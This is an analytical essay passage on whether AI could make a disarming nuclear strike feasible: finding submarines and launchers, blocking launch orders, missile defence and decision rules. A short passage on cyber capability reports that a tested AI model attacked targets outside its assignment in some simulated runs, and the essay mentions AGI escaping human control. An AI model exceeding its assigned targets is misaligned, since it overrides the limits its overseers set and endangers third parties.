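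Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to make the false messages hard to tell from real ones. Decoy vehicles are more expensive, but they don't have to fool the attacker every time. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's software correctly identifies 95 per cent of each. It will flag 140 vehicles as launchers, including 45 decoys, and miss five real launchers. The attacker can lower the software's threshold for flagging a vehicle to catch those five, but will then have to attack many more decoys.

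These tricks would be harder for a state that is far behind in AI. A good decoy has to look real on camera, on radar and in its radio signals at the same time, and its movements have to be plausible over several weeks. An attacker with much better AI might notice that the fake units never collect fuel, or that their crews never call home. The lagging state might not know which mistakes had exposed its decoys.

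The defender would still have the important advantage of being able to save its best countermeasures for a war. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may never practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so the attacker can't be confident that its software will recognise them. In a long conventional war the attacker could improve the software after it made mistakes, but a disarming strike would leave no chance to do so.

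The attacker could also avoid much of the search by stealing information about where the submarines are. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI might help a state hack into the systems a rival uses to track its own submarines. Netting and quiet propellers would not protect a submarine whose patrol schedule had been stolen. A defender can guard against this by letting crews choose their own routes and keeping no central record, although headquarters would then have less control over the submarines.

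Submarines, especially American ones, will probably remain hard to find. Hiding is less reliable for mobile launchers on land, because satellites are becoming cheap and the best protection, though low-tech, depends on discipline and early warning. Silos have already lost most of the protection that hardening once gave them. A large AI advantage would threaten mobile launchers sooner than submarines, and would endanger submarines mainly if it let a state build huge numbers of sensors and drones.

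### Tests that could settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about things armed forces could measure. A navy could send its own missile submarines on normal patrols and ask a separate team to find them with new sensors and AI. The team would have to report its contacts before learning where the submarines had been. The useful results would be the chance of detection at patrol speed and depth, the number of false alarms per day, and how long the team could follow each submarine before losing it. The United States may have run such tests, but the results would be secret.

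A similar trial on land could use a few dozen trucks with netting, decoys and crews trying to avoid detection. It should last for weeks and include bad weather. The longest gap between sightings would be more informative than the average, because a truck needs only one long gap to escape. The testers should also record the confidence the software reported each time it identified a launcher. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time is far safer if it reports 95 per cent confidence than if it reports 100 per cent.

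Of the three targets, silos are the easiest for an attacker to assess from test data, because states already measure their missiles' accuracy and reliability in test flights. The main unknowns are how much blast a rival's silos can withstand and whether the rival would launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived.

Even good results would apply only to the countermeasures tested. If the AI found every truck in a first trial, the test should let the hiders change their methods and try again without telling the other team how. The number of rounds the software needed to catch up would be a better guide to its performance in a real war than its score in any single round.

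## Whether the order to retaliate could be blocked

A submarine that survives a first strike will retaliate only if its crew receives an order to fire. An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might therefore try to stop the order by killing the people who can give it, cutting the links that carry it or corrupting the data that would prompt it. A state with a large AI advantage could plausibly delay the order. Preventing it altogether would be much harder, because one short message would be enough and the attacker would have to block every route for weeks.

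### From the sensor to the weapon

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the American system would respond to an imagined Russian attack. Infrared satellites would probably detect the missiles first, and ground radars would then confirm the warning. Officers would bring the president into a series of conference calls. The president would prove his identity with codes from a card and choose a war plan, and the Pentagon's command centre would turn his choice into a short encrypted message.

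That message would go out by several routes at once, including satellites and aircraft. Some of the aircraft trail long wire antennas that transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive the order without surfacing. Crews would check the message against sealed codes, and no one could launch alone. An attack with missiles from another continent might leave 15 to 30 minutes for all this, and an attack from a nearby submarine only a few minutes.

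| Step | How an attacker might interfere | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | Blind the sensors or corrupt their data | Satellites and radars work on different principles |
| Decide to retaliate | Kill or isolate the leader | Successors and airborne command posts |
| Send the order | Jam or destroy satellites and transmitters | Several routes carry the same message |
| Check it and fire | Make crews doubt that the order is genuine | Crews already hold the codes they need |

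Pentagon guidance calls for two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, because a training tape caused a false alarm in 1979 and a faulty computer chip caused another in 1980. This protects against mistaken launches, but it could also help an attacker delay retaliation. If the radars stopped working, officers would have to decide whether to trust the satellites alone.

The American system has other weak points. Many important sites are close to Washington or Colorado Springs, and the command aircraft depend on airbases and refuelling. A former head of US Strategic Command called the main warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets".

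An order to retaliate may be easier to block in countries other than the United States. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that the United States has more than 200 separate NC3 systems by some estimates. India and Pakistan have far less infrastructure and keep their command centres closer to their political leaders, which raises the concern that one failure could disable the whole system. China has a simpler system than the United States and can add modern technology faster, because it has less Cold War equipment to replace.

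Corrupted data could delay the order to retaliate even if every communications link worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, worries that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape leaders' beliefs without their knowledge, and warns that an adversary could fake recordings of political or military leaders. An attacker would only have to create doubt, because a president who spent ten minutes wondering which reports were real might lose the chance to launch on warning. But the same interference could convince a frightened government that an attack had begun.

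Analysts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Saltini and colleagues think it is highly likely that the United States has begun adding it, and cite agreements between AI companies and American nuclear weapons laboratories. Those agreements cover research and risk testing, so they are weak evidence that AI has entered the network that carries launch orders. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. This seems to conflict with testimony he quotes, in which the commander of American nuclear forces said his command would use AI to speed up decisions.

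### How much a delay is worth

A short delay in the launch order can be enough to keep missiles in silos from being launched. If warheads are 15 minutes away and the order takes 20 minutes to arrive, the silos may already be destroyed. The United States deliberately doesn't say whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions, or after the whole attack, so an attacker can't be sure how long a delay it needs.

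A delay matters for submarines only if the attacker can find and destroy them before it ends. The table applies the earlier search formula to one submarine and two of the hunting forces from the previous calculations. The assumptions favour the hunters, and the table counts a submarine as lost once they find it.

| Delay | Chance that ten attack submarines find it | Chance that 10,000 drones find it |
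|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | less than 0.1% | 6% |
| 1 day | 2% | 80% |
| 1 week | 11% | more than 99.9% |

Delaying the order by an hour would therefore do little to help an attacker destroy submarines, even if it had thousands of drones. A day's delay could help that attacker a great deal, but would barely help one with today's hunting forces. Mobile launchers fall in between, since the attacker could take half an hour or less to destroy a truck that its satellites were following, while a truck in a tunnel might be safe for days.

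Delaying the order for long is difficult for the attacker because the defender can keep trying to send it. Suppose the defender has three independent routes to a submarine, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. The chance that all three fail on the first day is 73 per cent. If the defender makes repairs and tries again every day at the same odds, the chance that nothing gets through in a week falls to 11 per cent. However, if all three routes share a flaw that the defender can't find, the chance that nothing gets through all week could stay at 90 per cent, and an attacker with much better AI would look for such a flaw.

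### Cyberattack

AI has quickly become better at cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Only seven months earlier, OpenAI had for the first time rated a newly launched model "High", the level below. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined the Critical level by abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

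The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra on simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The higher rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to exceed instructions as well as greater skill.

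These results don't show that AI could block a launch order. Much of the American NC3 system is old, and Hays says its analogue equipment is less exposed to some modern cyberattacks. An AI system that can break into companies over the internet can't use the same route into a network with no internet connection. But this protection is shrinking because the United States is replacing old equipment with digital systems, and Hays warns of new weaknesses where the old and new equipment connect.

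The duplicated links also use different technologies, so a flaw in a satellite terminal would not disable a low-frequency transmitter. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. A state far behind in AI would benefit less from this, but it could still disconnect equipment or go back to simpler radios.

The greatest obstacle to a cyberattack is probably that the attacker can't rehearse on its rival's real network. It could also lose access overnight if the rival replaced a component. Even a 90 per cent success rate would leave a frightening risk of nuclear retaliation. Cyberattack is therefore more useful for adding a few minutes of confusion to a wider attack on silos than for stopping submarines from retaliating.

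### Orders that survive the loss of leaders

States have long planned for the possibility that an attack would kill their leaders. Every new British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if they lose all contact with Britain. The reported options include retaliating, holding fire and leaving the decision to the commander. British crews can also fire without an unlocking code from shore.

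If an attacker destroyed London and cut every link to the submarine, the submarine's commander would therefore open the letter. It might tell him not to fire, but the attacker couldn't know that. The arrangement is slow, because the commander must first satisfy himself that the government is gone, but a submarine can wait if nobody can find it. Hays says there is no public evidence that American submarines carry such letters.

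Another solution is to let more people give the order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an early version of their study of automated nuclear threats, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Today, if ground command centres fail, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. The aircraft can also send launch commands directly to missiles in silos.

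The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Once officials had switched it on, the system monitored radiation, ground vibration and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Crews could then fire rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

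People who knew Perimeter disagree about how automatic it was. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former general in the Soviet missile forces, described a system that could launch the missiles without any human decision. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter, said the officers in the bunker had to decide whether to launch. The journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* supports Yarynich's account, reporting that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. Schwartz and Horowitz also call the system semi-autonomous. Perimeter may still be active in some form, but outsiders can't check how much of the decision people now make.

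### A survey experiment on automated threats

Automation might also make a nuclear threat more believable, since a computer can be programmed to carry it out even though doing so would be suicidal. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea with members of the British public and members of parliament (MPs). Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

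In one version, a human would carry out the threat. In the other, a Russian AI system would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated version specified that the system was on. The first survey also stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The later two surveys left this out, so their versions differed less starkly.

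| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | one | one | both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO acted | up 12.3 points | up | none found (about 39% for both) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | down | no significant effect | down about 9 points |
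| Effect on the perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | up over 13 points | up | no significant effect |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the human one. Automation therefore gave Russia an advantage, but between 42 and 47 per cent of people still supported defying the automated threat.

The result for MPs is odd because they became less willing to defy the threat even though they didn't think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In their summary for War on the Rocks, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more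 credible and made respondents more willing to back down. They leave out that the MPs, who are closest to real decision-makers, did not find automated threats more credible.

The experiment is also more relevant to blackmail than to retaliation. A threat to use nuclear weapons over Estonia is hard to believe, so automation has a lot of room to make it more credible. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, so automation would mainly make the order more likely to get through. A rival would also have to believe that the system existed and was on, which the participants did not have to work out for themselves.

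### Surer retaliation and accidental launch

Delegation and automation make retaliation harder to block, but they can also make an accidental launch more likely, as can other measures that protect a retaliatory force. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automatic system cut the yearly risk of a disarming attack from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent but added a 0.1 per cent risk of accidental launch. The country would be no safer, and its rivals would face a new danger. No government could measure the real risks with any confidence.

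The risk depends heavily on what triggers the system. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and didn't report an attack. A machine that launched on warning might have started a war that night. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would not have acted on that warning alone, because it also needed signs of an explosion and a broken link to the leadership. The system in their experiment was the more dangerous kind, since it would fire on a sensor report.

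Yarynich argued that Perimeter could make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. This is a good argument for a system that waits for nuclear explosions and leaves the decision to a person, but not for one that replaces officers like Petrov, who judge whether a warning is real.

Even a system that works as designed could misread events. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) distinguishes accidental escalation, caused by events such as malfunctions, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a deliberate step without realising how threatening it looks to the other. Many communications satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If an enemy attacked them to win a conventional war, the state that relied on them could mistake the loss of communications for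 the start of a nuclear strike.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments won't let AI make launch decisions, because enemies could manipulate its inputs and there is no data from nuclear wars to train it on. These are strong objections to an AI system that has to judge whether to retaliate, but the lack of training data matters less for a system with fixed rules, such as Perimeter.

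The legal barriers are weaker than AI Frontiers suggests. It cites an American defence law for 2025, but Hays describes the relevant section as a policy statement that AI "should not compromise" the principle that a launch requires human action. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement isn't binding. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control, while Russia has not.

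A state with submarines at sea can get much of the benefit of automation from written orders and a few trusted deputies, while keeping a person who can question a faulty sensor reading. A state that keeps most of its weapons in silos has a harder choice, because the weapons might be destroyed before a deputy could take over. It would have the most reason to automate launch on warning, where a false alarm is most dangerous.

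## Whether surviving missiles could be intercepted

If some missiles survive a first strike and their crews receive the order to fire, the attacker's last protection is to intercept them in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a defence can try to hit it in three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, it falls back through the atmosphere and reaches its target within about a minute.

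### What limits each phase

In the boost phase, a missile is bright and still carries all its warheads, so one hit can stop them all. But the interceptor has to arrive before the missile's engines stop. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates that an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air usually has to be launched within about 500 km of the intercept point. China's silo field at Hami is about 2,000 km from the nearest coast. Even after a hit, a warhead can survive and fall short of its target, perhaps in Canada.

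The midcourse phase gives the defence more time, but it is also when decoys work best. With no air to slow them down, a metal-coated balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The rival can also put the real warhead inside a balloon, or break up the missile's last stage so that the pieces show up on radar. It could also set off a warhead in space to hide the ones behind it. The American Physical Society says a one-megaton explosion at 400 km would create an electrically charged cloud more than 400 km wide, which would block the main American tracking radars.

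Air strips away light decoys in the terminal phase, but only in about the last ten seconds before impact. Interceptors therefore have to be close to the target, and each base can protect only a limited area, such as one city. Suppose a country puts ten interceptors that never miss around each of its 50 largest cities. A rival with 11 surviving warheads could destroy one city by sending them all there, because the other 490 interceptors would be too far away to help.

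### The present American system

Only one American system defends the whole country against intercontinental missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, all designed to intercept missiles in the midcourse phase. The American Physical Society expects the system to cost about $90 billion in total.

The system hit its target in 11 of the 20 tests since 1999, under favourable conditions. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none used several attacking missiles at once. When tests included decoys, the testers made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart.

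In a real attack, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, four of them will stop an object 96 per cent of the time. If the failures share a cause, such as a design flaw, firing more interceptors helps much less. At four per object, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 objects, so a single missile carrying one warhead and ten good decoys would use them all up.

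The Pentagon is more optimistic. Its Missile Defense Agency rejected the physicists' conclusions when they first published them in 2022, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats*. The Pentagon's testing office says the system has proven able to stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists and the testing office could both be right, because a major nuclear power would not limit itself to simple countermeasures.

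Recent successes against shorter-range missiles are weak evidence that intercontinental ones could be intercepted. Aschenbrenner's figure of a 99 per cent interception rate for Israel's defence against Iran in April 2024 includes slow drones and cruise missiles. According to the American Physical Society, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, about half of which failed on their own, and the defenders stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Those missiles travelled at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead, and Iran had given advance warning.

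### Why a defence in orbit needs so many interceptors

Interceptors in space could reach missiles over the middle of China or Russia. President Trump ordered such a system in January 2025 as part of a national missile defence that he later named Golden Dome.

Interceptors in low orbit can't stay above one place. They circle the Earth in about an hour and a half while the Earth turns beneath them, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the world. A satellite 36,000 km up can stay above one point on the equator, but an interceptor moving at 4 km a second would take two and a half hours to come down from there.

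Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many interceptors it would take, using a method from 1990. In simplified form, the number in orbit is

*n* × *A* / (π × (*v* × (*b* − *d*))²)

where *n* is the number of missiles launched together, *A* is the area of the Earth that the interceptors pass over, *v* is their speed, *b* is how long the missiles burn and *d* is the delay before an interceptor fires.

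Suppose China launches ten missiles at once from Hami, and each burns for 190 seconds. Satellites need time to spot the launch and work out where the missiles are heading, so the orbiting interceptors fire after 30 seconds. That leaves 160 seconds before the missiles burn out, and at 4 km a second an interceptor can travel 640 km in that time. Each can protect a circle of about 1.3 million square kilometres. To cover Hami, their orbits have to pass over everything between about 42 degrees north and 42 degrees south, which is 344 million square kilometres. Only about one interceptor in 270 is within reach when the missiles launch, so stopping ten missiles takes about 2,700 in orbit, or 5,400 if two are fired at each missile.

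The table repeats the calculation for other burn times and delays, with one interceptor for each of the ten missiles.

| How long the missiles burn | 15-second delay | 30-second delay | 45-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 2,200 | 2,700 | 3,300 |
| 100 seconds | 9,500 | 14,000 | 23,000 |
| 60 seconds | 34,000 | 76,000 | 304,000 |

Burn time makes the biggest difference, and the rival controls it. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 per cent heavier. A panel in the 1980s reportedly thought 60 seconds was possible if the missile gave up less than a fifth of its payload. No state appears to have deployed such missiles, but engineering them looks much easier than building tens of thousands more interceptors.

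The American Physical Society studied only North Korea and compared a liquid-fuel missile with a solid-fuel one that burns for a much shorter time. Its counts are for interceptors with a top speed of 4 km a second.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | With 30 extra seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One, liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| Ten, liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
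| One, solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten, solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers are higher than the simple formula gives, partly because the physicists allow for the time an interceptor takes to reach full speed. They would be higher still if the system also had to protect Alaska and the northern United States.

The number of interceptors needed grows with the number of missiles only if the missiles leave from roughly the same place within about three minutes, because after that other interceptors have moved into range. Missiles fired one at a time from surviving trucks in different provinces would be much easier to stop. A submarine is the worst case for the defence because it can fire all its missiles from one place. In 1991 a Soviet submarine launched 16 in under four minutes. Submarines are also the weapons most likely to survive a first strike.

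### What Golden Dome would cost

In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*. The official figure has since risen to $185 billion, SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reported.

On 12 May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities Trump's order describes would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* attributes most of this cost to 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $743 billion and could engage only ten missiles at a time. Without them, the total would fall to $448 billion (Defense One, 2026). Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think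 tank, has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors in space.

The budget office estimated the cost of its own design, because the Pentagon has published few details of the real one. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has testified that outside estimates are too high because they multiply the cost of older systems (quoted in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)). But he has also told Congress that he won't put space-based interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

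The owner of a constellation also has to replace a fifth of it every year, because satellites that low lose height to air resistance and burn up after about five years. Keeping 7,800 interceptors in orbit for 20 years would take about 31,200 in total. At $743 billion, that is roughly $24 million each, including a share of the layer's other costs. Stein and colleagues use a best case of $1.3 million to build one, though they doubt anyone could achieve it. A complete interceptor of the type American warships carry costs nearly $30 million.

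### What AI could and could not improve

The cost of the interceptors is probably the easiest thing for AI to reduce. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) cites analysts who think building them will cost more than launching them. Rockets have already become much cheaper without AI, and Pimpale expects AI to save the most money on design, testing and production.

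AI could also help tell warheads from decoys. Software could combine radar and infrared readings over several minutes and look for small differences in how objects spin or cool. But current interceptors detect each object only as a point of light until a few seconds before impact, so they would need better sensors too. The software would also need examples of the rival's decoys, and the rival can test some of them indoors, where outsiders can't observe them. If a warhead and a decoy in identical balloons give the sensors the same readings, software can't tell them apart.

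Faster analysis could shorten the delay before interceptors fire. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the constellation of interceptors needed by about a third against missiles that burn for 190 seconds, and by more than half against missiles that burn for 100. The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning might save some time, but says nobody has worked out how much. A delay of 15 seconds would leave no time for a person to decide whether to fire. The system might fire at a peaceful space launch, or a rival could use up the interceptors by launching cheap rockets that resemble missiles.

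However, AI can't make satellites hover or make a rival's missile burn for longer. A better design could make an interceptor faster, but it would need more fuel and weigh much more. A laser would reach a missile almost instantly, but nobody has built one that can destroy a missile from hundreds of kilometres away.

### Stopping only what a first strike leaves

In his longer essay, Pimpale writes that missile defence "makes the whole scheme viable", since it would only have to stop the missiles that a first strike missed. He thinks AI could make it affordable for a superpower to have about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

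By the simple formula, with a 30-second delay, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 370 missiles at once if the missiles burned for 190 seconds, far more than the 20 that survived in the earlier example of a surprise attack on China. The number falls to about 70 for missiles that burn for 100 seconds and about 13 for those that burn for 60 seconds. If each target needs two interceptors, all three numbers halve. So his constellation could probably stop the survivors of today's Chinese force, but it might fail against a force designed to beat it.

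Combining a defence with a first strike also improves the cost-exchange ratio, which looks hopeless for a defence alone. The budget office's figures come to about $74 billion for each missile that the space layer can engage. If another missile costs the rival $100 million, the defender has to spend about $740 to offset each dollar the rival spends, or $7.40 if the defender's costs fall a hundredfold. But if a first strike destroys 95 per cent of the rival's missiles, the rival has to build 20 more, for $2 billion, to be left with one more. The defender then has to spend $37 for each dollar the rival spends, or 37 cents after a hundredfold fall in its costs. This is the best argument for taking missile defence seriously as part of a disarming strike, although it depends on an extremely large fall in costs and a very successful strike.

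The weaker state could improve its missiles instead of building more of the same kind. Faster-burning engines would require the defender to have about five times as many interceptors. Putting more warheads and decoys on each missile would make interception after the boost phase harder. Normally, one small rocket stage carries all of a missile's warheads and releases them in turn, so an interceptor that hits this stage early stops most of them. Stein and colleagues say that in 2017 Russia tested a design that gives each warhead its own small stage, and some analysts think a new Chinese missile also uses this design.

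The rival could also attack the satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended interceptors in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons needed to destroy them. Existing Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons are probably much more expensive than the ones in that study. At least five of Russia's mobile missile divisions also have lasers that can dazzle satellites, and American officials say Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. Detonating one could damage many satellites at once, including Russia's own.

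In a surprise attack, though, most ground-based anti-satellite weapons would also be targets, and some would not survive. The rival could avoid this by attacking the constellation while the other side was still building it, but that might start the war the rival was trying to prevent.

### Retaliation that avoids missile defence

A state can also retaliate with weapons that don't follow an ordinary missile's path. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, large enough to need a specially adapted submarine, that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal city. In October 2025 President Putin announced a successful test. Missile defences could not intercept it. But it would take days to cross an ocean, and thousands of cheap underwater drones might detect it, because anything moving that fast underwater is noisy. An attacker could also destroy it in port, along with the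 submarine that carries it.

Cruise missiles fly low enough to stay below the horizon of most radars. A radar on a 20-metre mast can't detect a missile flying at 50 metres until it is about 48 km away, which leaves the defender around three minutes if the missile flies at airliner speed. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, that could take a very long route around the defences. AI would help more against cruise missiles than against ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles are slow and fragile, so the defender mainly needs a very large number of cheap sensors and interceptors.

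Gliding weapons launch on a rocket, then separate and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, mostly below the height at which midcourse interceptors work. They remain vulnerable to interceptors in orbit while the rocket burns. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, may be able to reach the United States over the South Pole, where there are fewer American radars, but it is also vulnerable to interceptors in orbit during its boost phase.

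Nuclear weapons hidden in the target country in advance would avoid both the first strike and the missile defence. A state could smuggle a warhead into a port in a shipping container, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks. A handful of such weapons could deter an attack as well as a submarine could, but they would be extremely dangerous to own. A warhead in a rented warehouse could be stolen, and if the other country found one in peacetime, it might treat the discovery as the start of a war. To deter anyone, the owner would have to reveal that the weapons existed, which would start a search that AI might make much faster. The owner would also need a reliable way to send them the order to detonate.

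### Threatening to darken the climate

Goldstein and Salib describe a threat that doesn't require any weapons to reach the attacker. A state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, smoke from huge fires would rise into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail worldwide, including in the attacker's country.

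Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere could lead to about 255 million deaths from famine, and that 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, could lead to more than 5 billion. But those amounts of soot rest on assumptions about how cities burn. In 2018 researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. Other scientists replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too weak a fire.

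In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a study requested by Congress. They examined each step from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, harvests and food supplies, and found major uncertainties at every one. Among the most important are how much material would burn and how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The Academies called for better data and for research groups to compare their models, and did not settle on a single forecast.

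This uncertainty could deter an attacker, who would have to consider the worst case. An attack that burned many of the rival's cities could also bring famine to the attacker's own country, even without retaliation. A strike on desert silos would start far fewer fires, so an attacker planning a disarming strike has less reason to worry about the smoke it would cause.

The threat to detonate a stockpile at a remote site is weak for the same reason. Burning forests might add some smoke, but probably not enough. The 2017 wildfires in British Columbia sent about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, with little effect on the climate. Matching Xia and colleagues' smallest case would take at least 16 times as much, and far more in practice because only a small part of wildfire smoke is soot.

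To be sure of making enough smoke for a severe effect, the state would have to burn its own cities. Few rivals would believe that a government would do this after a disarming strike that had left most of those cities standing. The state would also have to keep the warheads near the cities, where an attacker could look for them. The warheads would be safest deep inside a mountain, but detonating them there would produce almost no smoke.

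## How sure an attacker would have to be

A state that could find submarines, delay launch orders and intercept missiles still couldn't know beforehand that all of this would work on the same day. Its leader would have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect leaders to insist on near-certainty. Whether that makes sense depends on how much the attacker would gain, how much damage retaliation would do and what the attacker would lose even without retaliation.

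### The decision rule

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple rule for this choice. Let π be the chance that a first strike prevents all retaliation, *V* the value of the prize, *D* the damage if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of attacking, which the attacker pays either way. On average, the attack is worth

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

If waiting would leave things as they are, it is worth zero, and attacking pays only if the prize is larger than

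(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If the attack itself does the attacker no harm, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth at least *D*/9, and one with a 99 per cent chance needs only *D*/99. The table uses the earlier example, in which all-out war did 1,000 units of harm.

| Chance of success | Smallest prize, if attacking costs nothing | The same in units | Smallest prize, if attacking costs 100 units |
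|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *D* | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 90% | *D*/9 | 111 | 222 |
| 99% | *D*/99 | 10 | 111 |
| 99.9% | *D*/999 | 1 | 101 |

Lasting dominance was worth 300 units in the earlier example. A 77 per cent chance of success would justify an attack that cost nothing, and 85 per cent would justify one that cost 100 units. So under this rule, a rational leader doesn't always need near-certainty. For an island worth 10 units, the leader would need to be 99 per cent sure if the attack cost nothing, and even certainty wouldn't justify an attack that cost 100.

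A leader has reasons not to attack besides the risk of retaliation and the expense of the weapons. Fallout could kill people in allied countries, the rival's army might still fight, other governments might break off trade, and the leader may be reluctant to kill large numbers of foreigners. Once success is almost certain, these reasons matter far more than the risk of retaliation, and a leader who thinks a nuclear first strike is always wrong will never order one.

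Tan assumes that the decision-makers are risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 cities as no worse than the certain loss of one. A leader who finds the gamble more frightening than that would need a larger prize. He also assumes that a state that waits is safe. Suppose instead that it expects its rival to attack anyway with probability *q* and do the same damage. The prize then only has to exceed

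(*I* + (1 − π − *q*)*D*) / π

If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of success and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking anyway, the expected damage is the same whether the state attacks or waits. Almost any prize worth more than the other losses from attacking is then enough. A leader who fears being attacked may therefore accept a much less reliable plan than one who feels safe.

Strategists call an attack pre-emptive if the attacker believes its enemy is about to strike. A state starts a preventive war without that belief, because it expects to be in a worse position later. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower ruled out preventive war, but a pre-emptive strike on Soviet military targets became a standard part of American planning.

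Tan gives the nuclear rule mainly to contrast it with the race to build AGI. He argues that an AGI that escaped human control would harm every country, whoever built it, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to race. He also assumes that the winner would face no credible second strike. That is the point in dispute, and his model provides no evidence for it.

### How many of 600 warheads would get through

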